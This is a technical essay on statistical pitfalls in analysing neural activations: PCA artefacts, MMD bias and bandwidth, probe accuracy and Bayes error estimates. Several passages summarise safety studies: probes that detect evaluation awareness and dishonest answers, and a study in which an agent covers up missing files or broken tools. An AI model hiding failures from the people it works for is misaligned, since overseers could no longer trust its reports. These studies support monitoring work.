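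If a researcher keeps only the leading directions of the covariance, the result can depend on how many are kept. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) measured distances between 1,200 sentences this way in four language models. It tested whether exact translations lie closest together, sentences about different concepts further apart, and free paraphrases of the same idea furthest apart. For last-token activations halfway through the network, this pattern was absent with 128 directions in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 4. It appeared with 256 directions in Llama and Qwen, and with 512 in Gemma. The results became unstable as the number of directions approached 1,200.

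Godoy Ortiz argues that an artefact of using too few directions would be strongest at small numbers and fade as the number grew, but the opposite happened. This is a reasonable argument against this particular artefact, but a researcher who had tried only 128 directions would have missed the pattern in three of the four models.

### Waves produced by PCA

PCA can also produce regular shapes from noise when the data have an order, such as successive layers or tokens. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a demonstration by Shinn (2023), who applied PCA to smooth signals and to signals shifted in time. The components oscillated although the signals did not.

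*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post, explains why the principal components of smooth noise are approximately sine waves. The covariance between two positions depends mainly on the distance between them, so the covariance matrix is nearly constant along each diagonal. Multiplying a sequence by such a matrix smooths it in the same way at every position, which changes the height of a sine wave but not its shape. Sine waves are therefore approximately eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and those eigenvectors are the principal components.

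A random walk adds an independent random step to its previous position. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it the "null hypothesis" for ordered data. For a long walk in many dimensions, the first principal component follows half a cosine wave and accounts for about 61% of the variance. The second follows a full cosine wave and accounts for about 15%. Plotted against each other, the two components form a smooth parabola, which makes the random steps look like directed movement.

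A smooth arc from the first layer to the last is not evidence of an orderly computation, because a random walk can produce the same arc when projected to a few dimensions. The path through the layers would be a random walk if each layer added an independent random vector to the residual stream. The same applies to the path through a text's tokens if activations drift slowly from one token to the next. On the first principal component of a random walk, the first half of the positions lies on one side of the centre and the second half on the other. A researcher who labelled the halves "before the decision" and "after the decision" would therefore see perfect separation. The researcher could check this result by finding the component in some texts and testing whether it separates the same stages in others.

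### Features that a low-rank step hides

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may have nothing to do with the concept. *Uncertainties in Signal Recovery from Heterogeneous and Convoluted Time Series (2024)* describes a theoretical limit for a signal along one direction in otherwise uniform noise. When the numbers of dimensions and examples are both large, the top component is orthogonal to the signal if the signal's variance, relative to the noise, is below the square root of the ratio of dimensions to examples.

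With 4,096 dimensions and 200 examples, this threshold is 4.5. Two equally common classes with means s standard deviations apart add a variance of s²/4 along the line between them. A concept with s = 3 adds 2.25, so the top component would miss it, although an ideal classifier would misclassify only 6.7% of examples. PCA would start to detect the concept at about 810 examples.

A few large directions can also dominate a distance and hide differences along smaller ones. Godoy Ortiz tested whether sentences with related meanings have more similar activations, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. When activations were averaged over each sentence, the expected order appeared in at most 5% of layers. When the top five directions were removed, or eight in Pythia, it appeared in 19% to 76% of layers. The number removed matters here too, because no layer of Pythia shows the order with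 five or six removed. The paper reports results for every number from one to ten.

*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) gives a condition for a top-k subspace to be stable. The error in estimating the matrix must be smaller than the eigengap, the difference between the kth and (k + 1)th largest eigenvalues. The estimated subspace then stays close to the true one, and the sine of the angle between them is at most the error divided by the eigengap. Under further assumptions, the extra classification error is also bounded. The required number of examples grows as log d divided by the square of the eigengap.

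The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions and independent noise of variance 1, the estimation error is about 30, so the condition would require a gap of more than 30, but PCA begins to detect a direction when its extra variance exceeds 4.5. Huang tests the theory only on synthetic data, where the true matrix is known. A researcher with real activations would have to estimate the error, for example by comparing subspaces from separate halves of the data.

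A stable subspace may still be unrelated to the concept. The matrix is the average of hhᵀ over activations h and contains no labels, although Huang describes it as capturing the relation between activations and labels. A direction dominated by massive activations could therefore have a huge eigengap and pass the test.

### Random subspaces as a baseline

Researchers often compare a chosen subspace with random ones of the same dimension. This shows whether the chosen subspace is unusual, but it doesn't correct for how it was chosen. In the noise example with 100 examples per class, the mean-difference direction gives a separation of 9 and a random direction gives about 0.14, although neither contains any signal.

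*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions to check a probe that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. At every layer of six models, the AUC for random directions stayed near 0.5, while the probe reached 0.7 or more. The average for random directions would be about 0.5 even if they separated the two sets well, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1 and both orientations are equally likely. But the individual AUCs also varied little around 0.5, which shows that arbitrary directions don't separate the sets. The researchers obtained the probe's direction from separate pairs of prompts, which is better evidence against overfitting.

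For interventions, the comparison tests whether changing any subspace of that size would have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues remove a subspace from the activations and subtract the average effect of removing five random subspaces of equal rank. For their main arithmetic quantities, removal lowered the model's score for the correct answer by 0.85 logits more than the random removals did. But nine random directions out of 4,096 contain only about 0.2% of the variance on average, and the chosen ones may contain much more, so some of the difference could come from the size of the disturbance. Kumar and colleagues also note that the comparison cannot rule out that the intervention activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

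*Beyond Accuracy (2026)* shows why it is useful to include a baseline that removes high-variance directions. Removing directions associated with a text's language reduced an existing probe's accuracy at identifying that language. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left accuracy at 100%, which suggested that the language directions were special. But removing the top PCA directions, found without language labels, also reduced accuracy substantially in three models. New probes trained after the removal could still identify the language almost perfectly.

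Classifiers that use random subspaces can also be accurate. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models (2026)* studies image classifiers that first score a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. Replacing the concept directions with the same number of random ones reduced accuracy only slightly. Enough random projections can preserve most of the information in an activation, so high accuracy doesn't show that each score measures its named concept.

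Angles between subspaces also need a random baseline. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions (2025)* finds that random low-rank subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions are 88.7 degrees apart on average. Two concept subspaces at nearly right angles are therefore no more distinct than two random ones.

### Evidence that a signal is low-dimensional

A low-dimensional result can still be correct. A model could represent a concept along a single direction, and projecting onto that direction would then lose no information about the concept. The direct test is to find the direction in training data, then compare it on new examples with a probe that uses all coordinates. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) proposes this comparison for questions that require reasoning and questions that require factual recall. If the single direction does as well as the full probe, one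 dimension is enough to describe the difference in those data. The mean-difference direction in Lee and colleagues' hallucination study did worse than the full probe, although it did far better than chance on held-out answers.

The model's behaviour can provide further evidence. Kumar and colleagues fitted shapes such as helices to the activations inside each probe subspace, then removed only the five or fewer directions that the shape occupied. This reduced the model's arithmetic accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, which is 61% of the 12.6-point drop from removing the whole subspace.

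*Concepts Are Distributions (2026)* represents visual concepts as Gaussians and inserts them into a model that answers questions about images. The model performed about as well with rank-4 covariances as with rank-32 ones. When the researchers combined the mean of one concept with the covariance of another, the model named the concept that supplied the covariance 35% of the time and the one that supplied the mean 23%. The low-rank covariance therefore contained information the model could use, which a separability score alone could not have shown.

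## Maximum mean discrepancy and what a significant difference shows

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of activations without fitting a density or inverting a covariance matrix, so it avoids several errors that affect Gaussian distances. But the simplest estimate of MMD is positive even when both classes have the same distribution, and a difference can be statistically significant but far too small to separate the classes.

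### Definition from a kernel

MMD starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two activations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²),

which equals 1 when the activations coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ determines how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are independent draws from one class, and y and y′ from the other, then

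MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E is the average over draws. The first two terms are the average similarities within each class, and the last is twice the average similarity between classes. If the classes are identical, the terms cancel.

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012). MMD is the largest difference between a function's average over one class and its average over the other, among all functions that are smooth enough as measured by the kernel. The function with the largest difference is called the "witness function". Its value at any point is proportional to the point's average similarity to the first class minus its average similarity to the second, so it shows where the classes differ.

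The bell shape of a Gaussian kernel describes how similarity decreases with distance, so using one does not assume that the activations are Gaussian. Each similarity lies between 0 and 1, so a few huge values cannot dominate the average as they can dominate a variance. In the earlier outlier example, where fitted Gaussians gave a Bayes error of 10% instead of 49.5%, the squared MMD with γ = 1 is 0.00004, on a scale that runs up to 2.

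### Which differences a kernel detects

With the linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the class means. *DistDNA* (2026), a method for identifying language models from their responses, includes the linear kernel as a simple alternative to a Gaussian kernel. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in covariance. As Gretton and colleagues note, however, it cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis.

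The earlier example with one class at −1 and 1 and the other at −2, 0 and 2 has this property. The linear and degree-two kernels therefore give an MMD of zero, although the classes share no values. A Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.47.

The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", so the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With enough data, a test based on this kernel will detect any fixed difference between them, including differences in topic or format that have nothing to do with the concept.

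### Biased and unbiased estimates

Suppose a researcher has m activations from one class, x₁ to xₘ, and n from the other, y₁ to yₙ. The simplest estimate averages over all pairs in the sample:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums pair each activation with itself, and these self-pairs have a similarity of 1. The third sum has no self-pairs, so the estimate is too high on average. If the classes are identical, with m examples in each, and κ is the average similarity of two independent activations, the estimate averages

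(2/m)(1 − κ).

With m = 50 and a bandwidth so narrow that κ is almost zero, this is 0.04. The estimate would also be about 0.04 if the classes were far apart, because such a narrow kernel is close to zero for any two different activations. Taking the square root gives an MMD of 0.2, which looks even more like separation.

The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairs and divides the first two sums by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead. For identical classes it averages zero at any sample size, though individual estimates can be negative, as with cross-fitted distances. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes MMD as a legal test of whether machine-generated works are distinctive. It uses the unbiased estimate to compare results from samples of different sizes because the average for identical classes stays at zero.

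The bias matters less in a permutation test, which compares the MMD with values computed after shuffling the labels, because those values have the same bias. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data with replacement, is less suitable. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies a related distance between neural representations and warns that the bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero.

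Without such a test, a reader needs at least a baseline. *Hopscotch* (2025) removes attention blocks from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and uses MMD to measure how much its hidden states change. Rescaling the remaining parts reduced the MMD at layer 19 from 0.26 to 0.11. This suggests that rescaling helps, but 0.11 is hard to interpret on its own. With 100 independent examples per model and a typical bandwidth, the biased formula would give an unsquared MMD of about 0.11 even if the two distributions were identical.

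### Bandwidth and the loss of power in high dimensions

With a very wide bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel depends almost linearly on squared distance, so MMD compares little more than the class means. The usual compromise between a wide and a narrow bandwidth is the median rule, which sets γ to the median distance between activations in the pooled sample. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* uses this rule instead of tuning the bandwidth because it is quick, always gives the same answer and cannot overfit a particular comparison. If a researcher instead tries several bandwidths and reports the largest MMD, the permutation test must repeat that search for each shuffle.

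Unlike the Gaussian formulas, MMD with the median rule still depends on the scale of each coordinate. Multiplying one uninformative coordinate by 100 can make the median distance depend almost entirely on that coordinate and hide a difference in the others.

Even with a good bandwidth, MMD loses power (the chance of detecting a real difference) as dimensions increase. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that earlier simulations did not show this loss because the problem became easier as dimensions were added. For example, shifting every coordinate by 1 raises the KL divergence with each new coordinate. They instead shifted a single coordinate, which keeps the divergence constant.

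For Gaussians with independent coordinates and equal variances, they show that the median rule gives

MMD² ≈ s² / (e(d + 2)),

where e is 2.718, s is the Mahalanobis separation and d is the number of dimensions. The reason is that in high dimensions nearly all pairs of activations are about equally far apart, so a shift in one coordinate barely changes their similarity. The table shows the effect for s = 1, with 100 examples per class and a 5% significance level. The detection rates are approximate.

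| Dimensions | Bayes error | True squared MMD | Average biased estimate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 0.0036 | 0.016 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 30% |
| 4,096 | 31% | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 14% |

The biased estimate would also average 0.013 if the classes were identical. A researcher who knew the informative direction in advance could detect the difference almost every time, because the means differ by seven standard errors along that direction.

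Differences in variance are even harder to find. Reddi and colleagues show that under the median rule, the squared MMD falls as 1/d² when the classes differ only in the variance of one coordinate. A characteristic kernel would detect the difference with enough data, but that may be far more data than is available.

In their simulations, the median rule gave the highest power for Gaussian data, but wider bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel. In both cases, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. A non-significant MMD on thousands of coordinates is therefore weak evidence that two classes are the same.

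### Why significance does not give the size of a separation

MMD can't be converted to Bayes error in general, because it also depends on the kernel and the number of dimensions. Two Gaussian classes with s = 3 have a Bayes error of 6.7% in any dimension. Under the median rule, their squared MMD is about 0.03 in 100 dimensions and 0.0008 in 4,096.

With a Gaussian kernel, the total variation distance is at least MMD/√2, so a large true MMD guarantees some separability. But for s = 3 in 4,096 dimensions, this bound guarantees only that the Bayes error is at most 49%.

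The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference either, because it also depends on the number of examples. In the outlier example, a permutation test with 100,000 examples per class would usually find a significant difference, even though the best possible classifier is wrong 49.5% of the time.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where significance and size lead to different conclusions. It uses MMD to check whether a company is serving the language model it advertises. The data are the model's choices between equivalent tools, not its activations, and the kernel is 1 if two choices match and 0 otherwise. A permutation test found a significant difference between every one of 630 pairs of different models. It found none in 36 comparisons of a model with itself, but a test with the intended false-alarm rate of 5% would also find none about 16% of the time.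 Providers often add system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and with these added, the false-alarm rate was 7%.

The difference was significant for every pair of different models, so the p-values could not be used to tell which models were closely related. The MMD values could be compared for this purpose because Wang and colleagues used the same kernel and sample sizes throughout. On average, the squared MMD between a Qwen2.5 model and a model from another family was 2.1 times that between two Qwen2.5 models.

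### Classifiers as two-sample tests

Like MMD, a classifier can test whether two samples come from the same distribution, and its accuracy is easier to understand than an MMD value. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label one sample 0 and the other 1, train a classifier on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are identical and the test examples are independent, the number of correct answers follows the same distribution as the number of heads in as many fair coin tosses.

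They compared this test with MMD on conference papers from different subject areas, using 138 to 394 test examples. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of areas. The version of MMD that uses all pairs of examples detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair. But neither test is always better, because the classifier test has to set aside some data for training, and a linear classifier can miss a difference that a Gaussian kernel would detect.

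The classifier's main advantage here is that its accuracy measures the size of the difference separately from its significance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 51% would reach the 5% significance level about 88% of the time with 20,000 test examples, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula. That classifier is barely better than guessing, but a reader who saw only the p-value might think the classes were well separated. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% usually would not reach the same level with only 50 test examples.

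### MMD on hidden activations

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) use MMD to test how small, deliberately misleading changes to an image affect a network's activations. They trained 48 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, 45 of them on images altered in this way. They compared each network's activations for 1,000 clean test images with its activations for altered versions of the same images. They used the biased estimate, the median rule and 1,000 permutations.

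They interpret a p-value near 1 as a sign that the alteration left the activations essentially unchanged. Such a value can arise because the samples are paired, with an altered partner for every clean image. If the alteration barely changes the activations, the two samples almost coincide and their MMD is close to zero. Shuffling all 2,000 points breaks up the pairs, so nearly every shuffled MMD is larger and the p-value is close to 1. With independent samples from the same distribution, every p-value would be equally likely, so values near 1 would be as rare as values near 0.

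A high p-value from such a shuffle can therefore indicate that the points moved little, but it cannot rule out a systematic shift. Suppose 1,000 values follow a standard normal distribution and the alteration adds 0.05 to each. With the median rule, the p-value would be about 0.8, even though every point moved in the same direction. Swapping the "clean" and "altered" labels only within pairs would reveal the shift.

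The published p-values also come from a three-dimensional map of the 64-dimensional activations. The mapping method links each clean image to its altered version, which probably pulls each pair together and raises the p-values further.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, applied MMD to a language model. They gave Qwen3-14B multi-step tasks with a missing file or broken tool, and recorded its hidden states before it admitted the failure or covered it up. They then trained a kernel to make the MMD between 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs as large as possible relative to its standard error. A large MMD on those runs would be weak evidence, because the kernel was trained to produce one.

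Li and colleagues therefore scored 500 new runs by comparing each run's MMD from the honest examples with its MMD from the deceptive ones. Apart from a constant, this score is twice the run's average similarity to the deceptive examples minus twice its average similarity to the honest ones, so it uses the witness function as a classifier. Its AUC was 0.89 using all the steps before the model revealed what it would do. This is good evidence that the hidden states predict the outcome, but as they acknowledge, the labels describe behaviour, not an intention to deceive.

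### Benchmark prompts and real user prompts

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses MMD to test whether safety benchmarks resemble what people send to chatbots. Kaur compared 520 prompts from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The comparison used text representations based on word counts and on a small sentence-embedding model. Because it did not use activations from the models that the benchmarks evaluate, it cannot show whether those models represent a difference between tests and ordinary use.

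Kaur computed MMD, with a Gaussian kernel and the median rule, and the sliced Wasserstein distance. The reported values are 0.014 to 0.022 between the benchmarks and 0.014 to 0.020 between benchmarks and user queries. Kaur does not specify which distance these are or give values for shuffled labels. If they are squared MMDs from the biased formula, they are well above the 0.001 to 0.003 that identical distributions would give at these sample sizes. If they are unsquared MMDs, their squares are at most 0.0005, which could be sampling noise.

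The average similarities are easier to interpret. With the sentence embeddings, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to user queries. Kaur concludes only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. The benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, but that can't be tested with a sample of ordinary queries.

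## Probe accuracy and estimates of the Bayes error

A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can classify 1,000 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Accuracy on new examples is much better evidence, because a classifier achieved it and measuring it doesn't require assuming a density. But it can still mislead a researcher who picks the best of many layers, or who concludes from it that the model computed the concept.

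### Training accuracy

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Requiring a total of exactly +1 or −1 on each of 1,000 examples gives 1,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and the constant). Unless the activations are specially aligned, these equations have a solution for every set of labels.

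Cover proved the general result in 1965. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the two classes under every labelling of up to d + 1 points if the points are in general position, which means no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. With 2(d + 1) points, or 8,194 points in 4,096 dimensions, it can still separate them under exactly half of all labellings.

Penalising large weights doesn't necessarily prevent this. Hai and Li built sets of sentences in which 30% mentioned a demographic group and the other 70% were neutral and had random labels. Their probes had this penalty, but the training AUC stayed near 1, so the probes had fitted the random labels too. With 300 sentences in all, the AUC on held-out sentences was between 0.67 and 0.73. Even an ideal probe would average only about 0.755, because it can rank a pair correctly if at least one sentence mentions a group, which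 is true of 51% of pairs, but it ranks the rest at chance.

### What held-out accuracy guarantees

If a probe makes 20 mistakes on 100 independent test examples, its true error rate is below 28% with 95% confidence. The same bound applies to the Bayes error, because that is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. This holds for any distribution of activations, whereas the Gaussian "upper bounds" in earlier sections could fall far below the true Bayes error.

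Many papers report only the AUC, which also gives an upper bound on the Bayes error. If a score's true AUC is A, the Bayes error for equally common classes is at most √((1 − A)/2). An AUC of 0.9 therefore means a Bayes error of at most about 22%. For two Gaussians with equal covariances, the same AUC would imply a Bayes error of about 18%.

The guarantee requires test examples that are independent of each other and of the training data, so related prompts must stay on the same side of the split. The researcher must also finalize the probe, including its layer, before scoring it. Accuracy also depends on the class proportions. If 95% of the examples are negative, a probe that always predicts "negative" has an accuracy of 95%. For such data, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, recommend the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two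 classes and would be 50% here. In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), overall and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55 on a task that involved keeping a running count of open brackets in Python code, where a few counts are far more common than the others.

Held-out accuracy gives only an upper bound on the Bayes error. In the earlier example, where the class depends on whether an even number of the three properties hold, a linear probe would score 50% even though the classes do not overlap and the Bayes error is therefore zero.

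### Chance and the choice of layer

If a score has nothing to do with the label, its AUC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative test examples has a standard deviation of

√( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) ).

With 50 test examples of each class, the AUC of a probe with no signal has a standard deviation of 0.058. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers, tests them all on the same 100 examples and reports the best AUC. If no layer had any signal and the chance errors at different layers were independent, the reported AUC would average about 0.62. In practice the errors are correlated across layers, and with a correlation of 0.9 between any two layers, the average would be about 0.54.

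More test examples help, but slowly. With 1,000 examples and independent layers, the best of 32 layers would still average 0.54 accuracy, and lowering that to 0.51 would take about 14,000 examples. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its accuracy on another takes fewer examples.

Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base on mixed sentences like those above. The best layer's AUC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's, and in five of eight cases the best layer was layer 1 or 2. The smallest gains may be due to chance, because the best layer was picked from a set that includes the last and so can't score below it. But early layers could plausibly hold this information, since it depends mostly on which words occur.

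When probes reach their maximum accuracy at several layers, the "best" layer depends only on how the software breaks ties. Jiang found this in small networks trained to track the nesting depth of brackets, where the transformer's probes were already at their maximum at the first layer. If a researcher intervenes at the "best" layer, the tie-breaking rule determines the result.

### False positives from repeated cross-validation

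Researchers often repeat cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, with several random divisions of the same data, and average the results. The repetitions share the same examples, so averaging them barely reduces the error that comes from having drawn those examples. Treating five repetitions as independent measurements wrongly divides the standard deviation by √5. The threshold for significance at the 5% level then lies only 0.74 standard deviations above chance, and noise alone exceeds it 23% of the time.

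Hai and Li measured the actual rate of false positives. They replaced the activations with random noise and ran the rest of their analysis unchanged, usually 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

| Standard deviation assumed for the average AUC | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| Formula above, divided by √5 | 22% to 32% |
| Formula above | 7% to 11% |
| Formula above, multiplied by 1.4 | 2% to 4% |

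The middle row is still too high because probes in different cross-validation folds share training examples, which makes their errors correlated. The correlation widened the chance spread by 17% to 31%, and Hai and Li chose the factor of 1.4 to cover this with some margin. When they deliberately included some sentences more than once, the three rates rose to 37%, 22% and 12%, so the correction doesn't protect against duplicated examples.

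On pure noise, 24 uncorrected tests, one for each combination of model and attribute, produced at least one false positive 83% to 95% of the time. The corrected test, with a threshold of 5% divided by 24, reduced this rate to at most 3%.

A calibrated test can also miss a real difference. If only 5% of 300 sentences mention a group, an ideal probe averages an AUC of 0.549, but the AUC must reach about 0.555 to be significant in a single test at the 5% level. Hai and Li recommend describing such a null result as "underpowered", not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

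### Control tasks

A probe can do well on new examples by memorising the label each word had in training. A part-of-speech probe, for instance, could recognise the word from its activation and recall that label. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this ability. As *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes, a control task gives each word type a random label, so every occurrence of "dog" might count as class A in both the training and the test data. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

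Control tasks are still used, but they are informative only if the random labels follow a pattern that the probe could exploit. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of thought lets the model recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. The real AUC exceeded the control AUC for all 50 probes in the main analysis, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain the probes' performance.

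The control in *Cosine Misleads* (2026) is weaker. The study trains probes to read the answer, A to D, from vision-language models as they answer questions about images. The control assigns each question a random letter. Selectivity was above 25 percentage points at the state from which the model produces its answer, and below 10 at another position. But if each question occurs only once, memorising its letter doesn't help the probe with new questions, so the control accuracy should be close to the chance level of 25%, and selectivity only measures how far accuracy is above chance.

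*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports cases where selectivity is hard to interpret. In two Pythia models, selectivity was negative throughout training for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies. These properties depend on the rest of the sentence, so they are harder to read than a random label attached to a word. The activations may still contain the information despite the negative values, and selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training. For tasks about the frequency of word sequences, no sequence occurred in both the training and test data. The control probes did worse than predicting a constant, so their R² was negative. Subtracting this negative R² from the real probe's score made selectivity higher than the score itself.

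*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that a control task is unnecessary if the test words never occur in training. Its probes count characters in words, and memorised labels don't help with a new word. Testing on new words rules out memorisation, but a probe could still rely on something that correlates with the count, such as word length.

### Description length and few-example probes

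A small neural network used as a probe can reach similar accuracy on genuine and random labels, as *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) notes, citing Voita and Titov (2020). Voita and Titov proposed measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train a probe on everything sent so far. The next block takes fewer bits to send if the probe predicts it well.

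Suppose there are 1,000 labels from two equally common classes, and two probes both end up with 95% accuracy and well-calibrated probabilities. Both guess at first, but one reaches this accuracy after 50 examples and the other after 800. Each label takes 1 bit to encode while a probe is guessing and about 0.29 bits afterwards, so the totals are about 320 and 860 bits. The larger total reflects the second probe's slower learning, which would be expected if it had to memorise many separate cases.

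Examples of a model misbehaving may be rare, so researchers working on safety monitors have also studied how many examples a probe needs. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam emails in Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using as few as one positive example. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

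The result is encouraging but limited. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. They also kept only the emails that Gemma classified correctly, so the AUC doesn't cover the ones it got wrong. When they tested the email probes on text messages, the gain from extra negatives with 1 to 10 positives fell to 0.012.

Training a probe on a handful of examples is also easier than verifying it. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested theirs on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Someone with only ten positive examples left for testing would face a chance spread in AUC of 0.09, however many negative examples they had. With three positive examples, the spread would be 0.17.

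### Direct estimates of the Bayes error

A probe's error may be well above the Bayes error, so researchers have also tried to estimate the Bayes error directly, without assuming a shape for the data. The oldest method gives each example the label of its nearest neighbour. With unlimited data, the neighbour lies at practically the same point and has an independently drawn label. Where the probability of class 1 is η, the two labels disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), while the ideal classifier errs with probability min(η, 1 − η). It follows that the nearest-neighbour error, R, is at most twice the Bayes error, a result of Cover and Hart (1967) that *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) recounts. More precisely,

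½(1 − √(1 − 2R)) ≤ Bayes error ≤ R.

If R is 18%, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%.

Another method joins all the examples with the shortest network of lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the lines that connect examples from different classes. If the classes have the same distribution and are equally common, about half the lines do. The count estimates the Henze–Penrose divergence, which bounds the Bayes error more tightly than some older measures, according to *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (2018). With unlimited data, the share of lines between classes equals the nearest-neighbour error, so both methods give the same bounds.

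These results fail in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbour is far away. Take two Gaussian classes with 100 examples each and 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, whose means are three standard deviations apart. The squared distance between two examples averages about 8,200, and only 9 more if they belong to different classes. The nearest neighbour therefore has the wrong label about 46% of the time. Applying the formula to this error rate gives a "lower bound" of about 36%, although the Bayes error is 6.7%.

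Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, compared such estimators on simulated data with 2 to 30 features. Their target was for 95% of the errors to fall within a range of 5 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate overall, but it needed at least 1,000 examples per class to meet the target, and 2,500 with only four features. Other methods overtook it as the number of features grew, but they didn't reach the target either. The table shows results for one case with 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, where one class has three clusters and the other has two clusters between them.

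| Estimate | Estimate minus true Bayes error, in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour upper bound | −0.3 to +10.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour lower bound | −9.6 to +5.0 |
| Spanning-tree upper bound | +1.9 to +17.9 |
| Spanning-tree lower bound | −4.2 to +6.7 |
| Error rate of the ideal classifier on the same examples | −1.9 to +1.7 |

Both "lower bounds" often exceeded the true Bayes error. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the same on simulated peer reviews and credit reports whose Bayes error is known exactly. Even with 4,000 examples, the nearest-neighbour interval often lay entirely above the true value.

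Errors in this direction hide separation, so they don't create phantom features, but estimating each class's density with a kernel can. If an example contributes to its own class's density estimate, it raises that estimate at the point where the researcher evaluates it. With a narrow kernel, every example then seems to belong clearly to its own class, and the estimated error approaches zero even for classes with identical distributions. Wheat and colleagues observe that this method tends to underestimate the error in high dimensions and propose leaving each example out of its own density estimate. Comparing examples with themselves also biases the simplest estimate of MMD.

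Nobody knows the true Bayes error for real activations, but an estimator of it can still be tested. In *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) replace a fraction ρ of the labels with random ones. For two equally common classes, this raises a Bayes error of R to exactly R + ρ(½ − R). If the Bayes error is 10%, randomising half of the labels must raise it to 30%, and randomising all of them to 50%. An estimator that gives 5% on completely random labels is therefore useless for that dataset, whatever its estimate on the real labels.

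### Estimates from soft labels

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) avoids the problem of dimension by not using the inputs. Its method requires a "soft label" for each example, the probability η that the example belongs to class 1, and averages min(η, 1 − η) over the examples.

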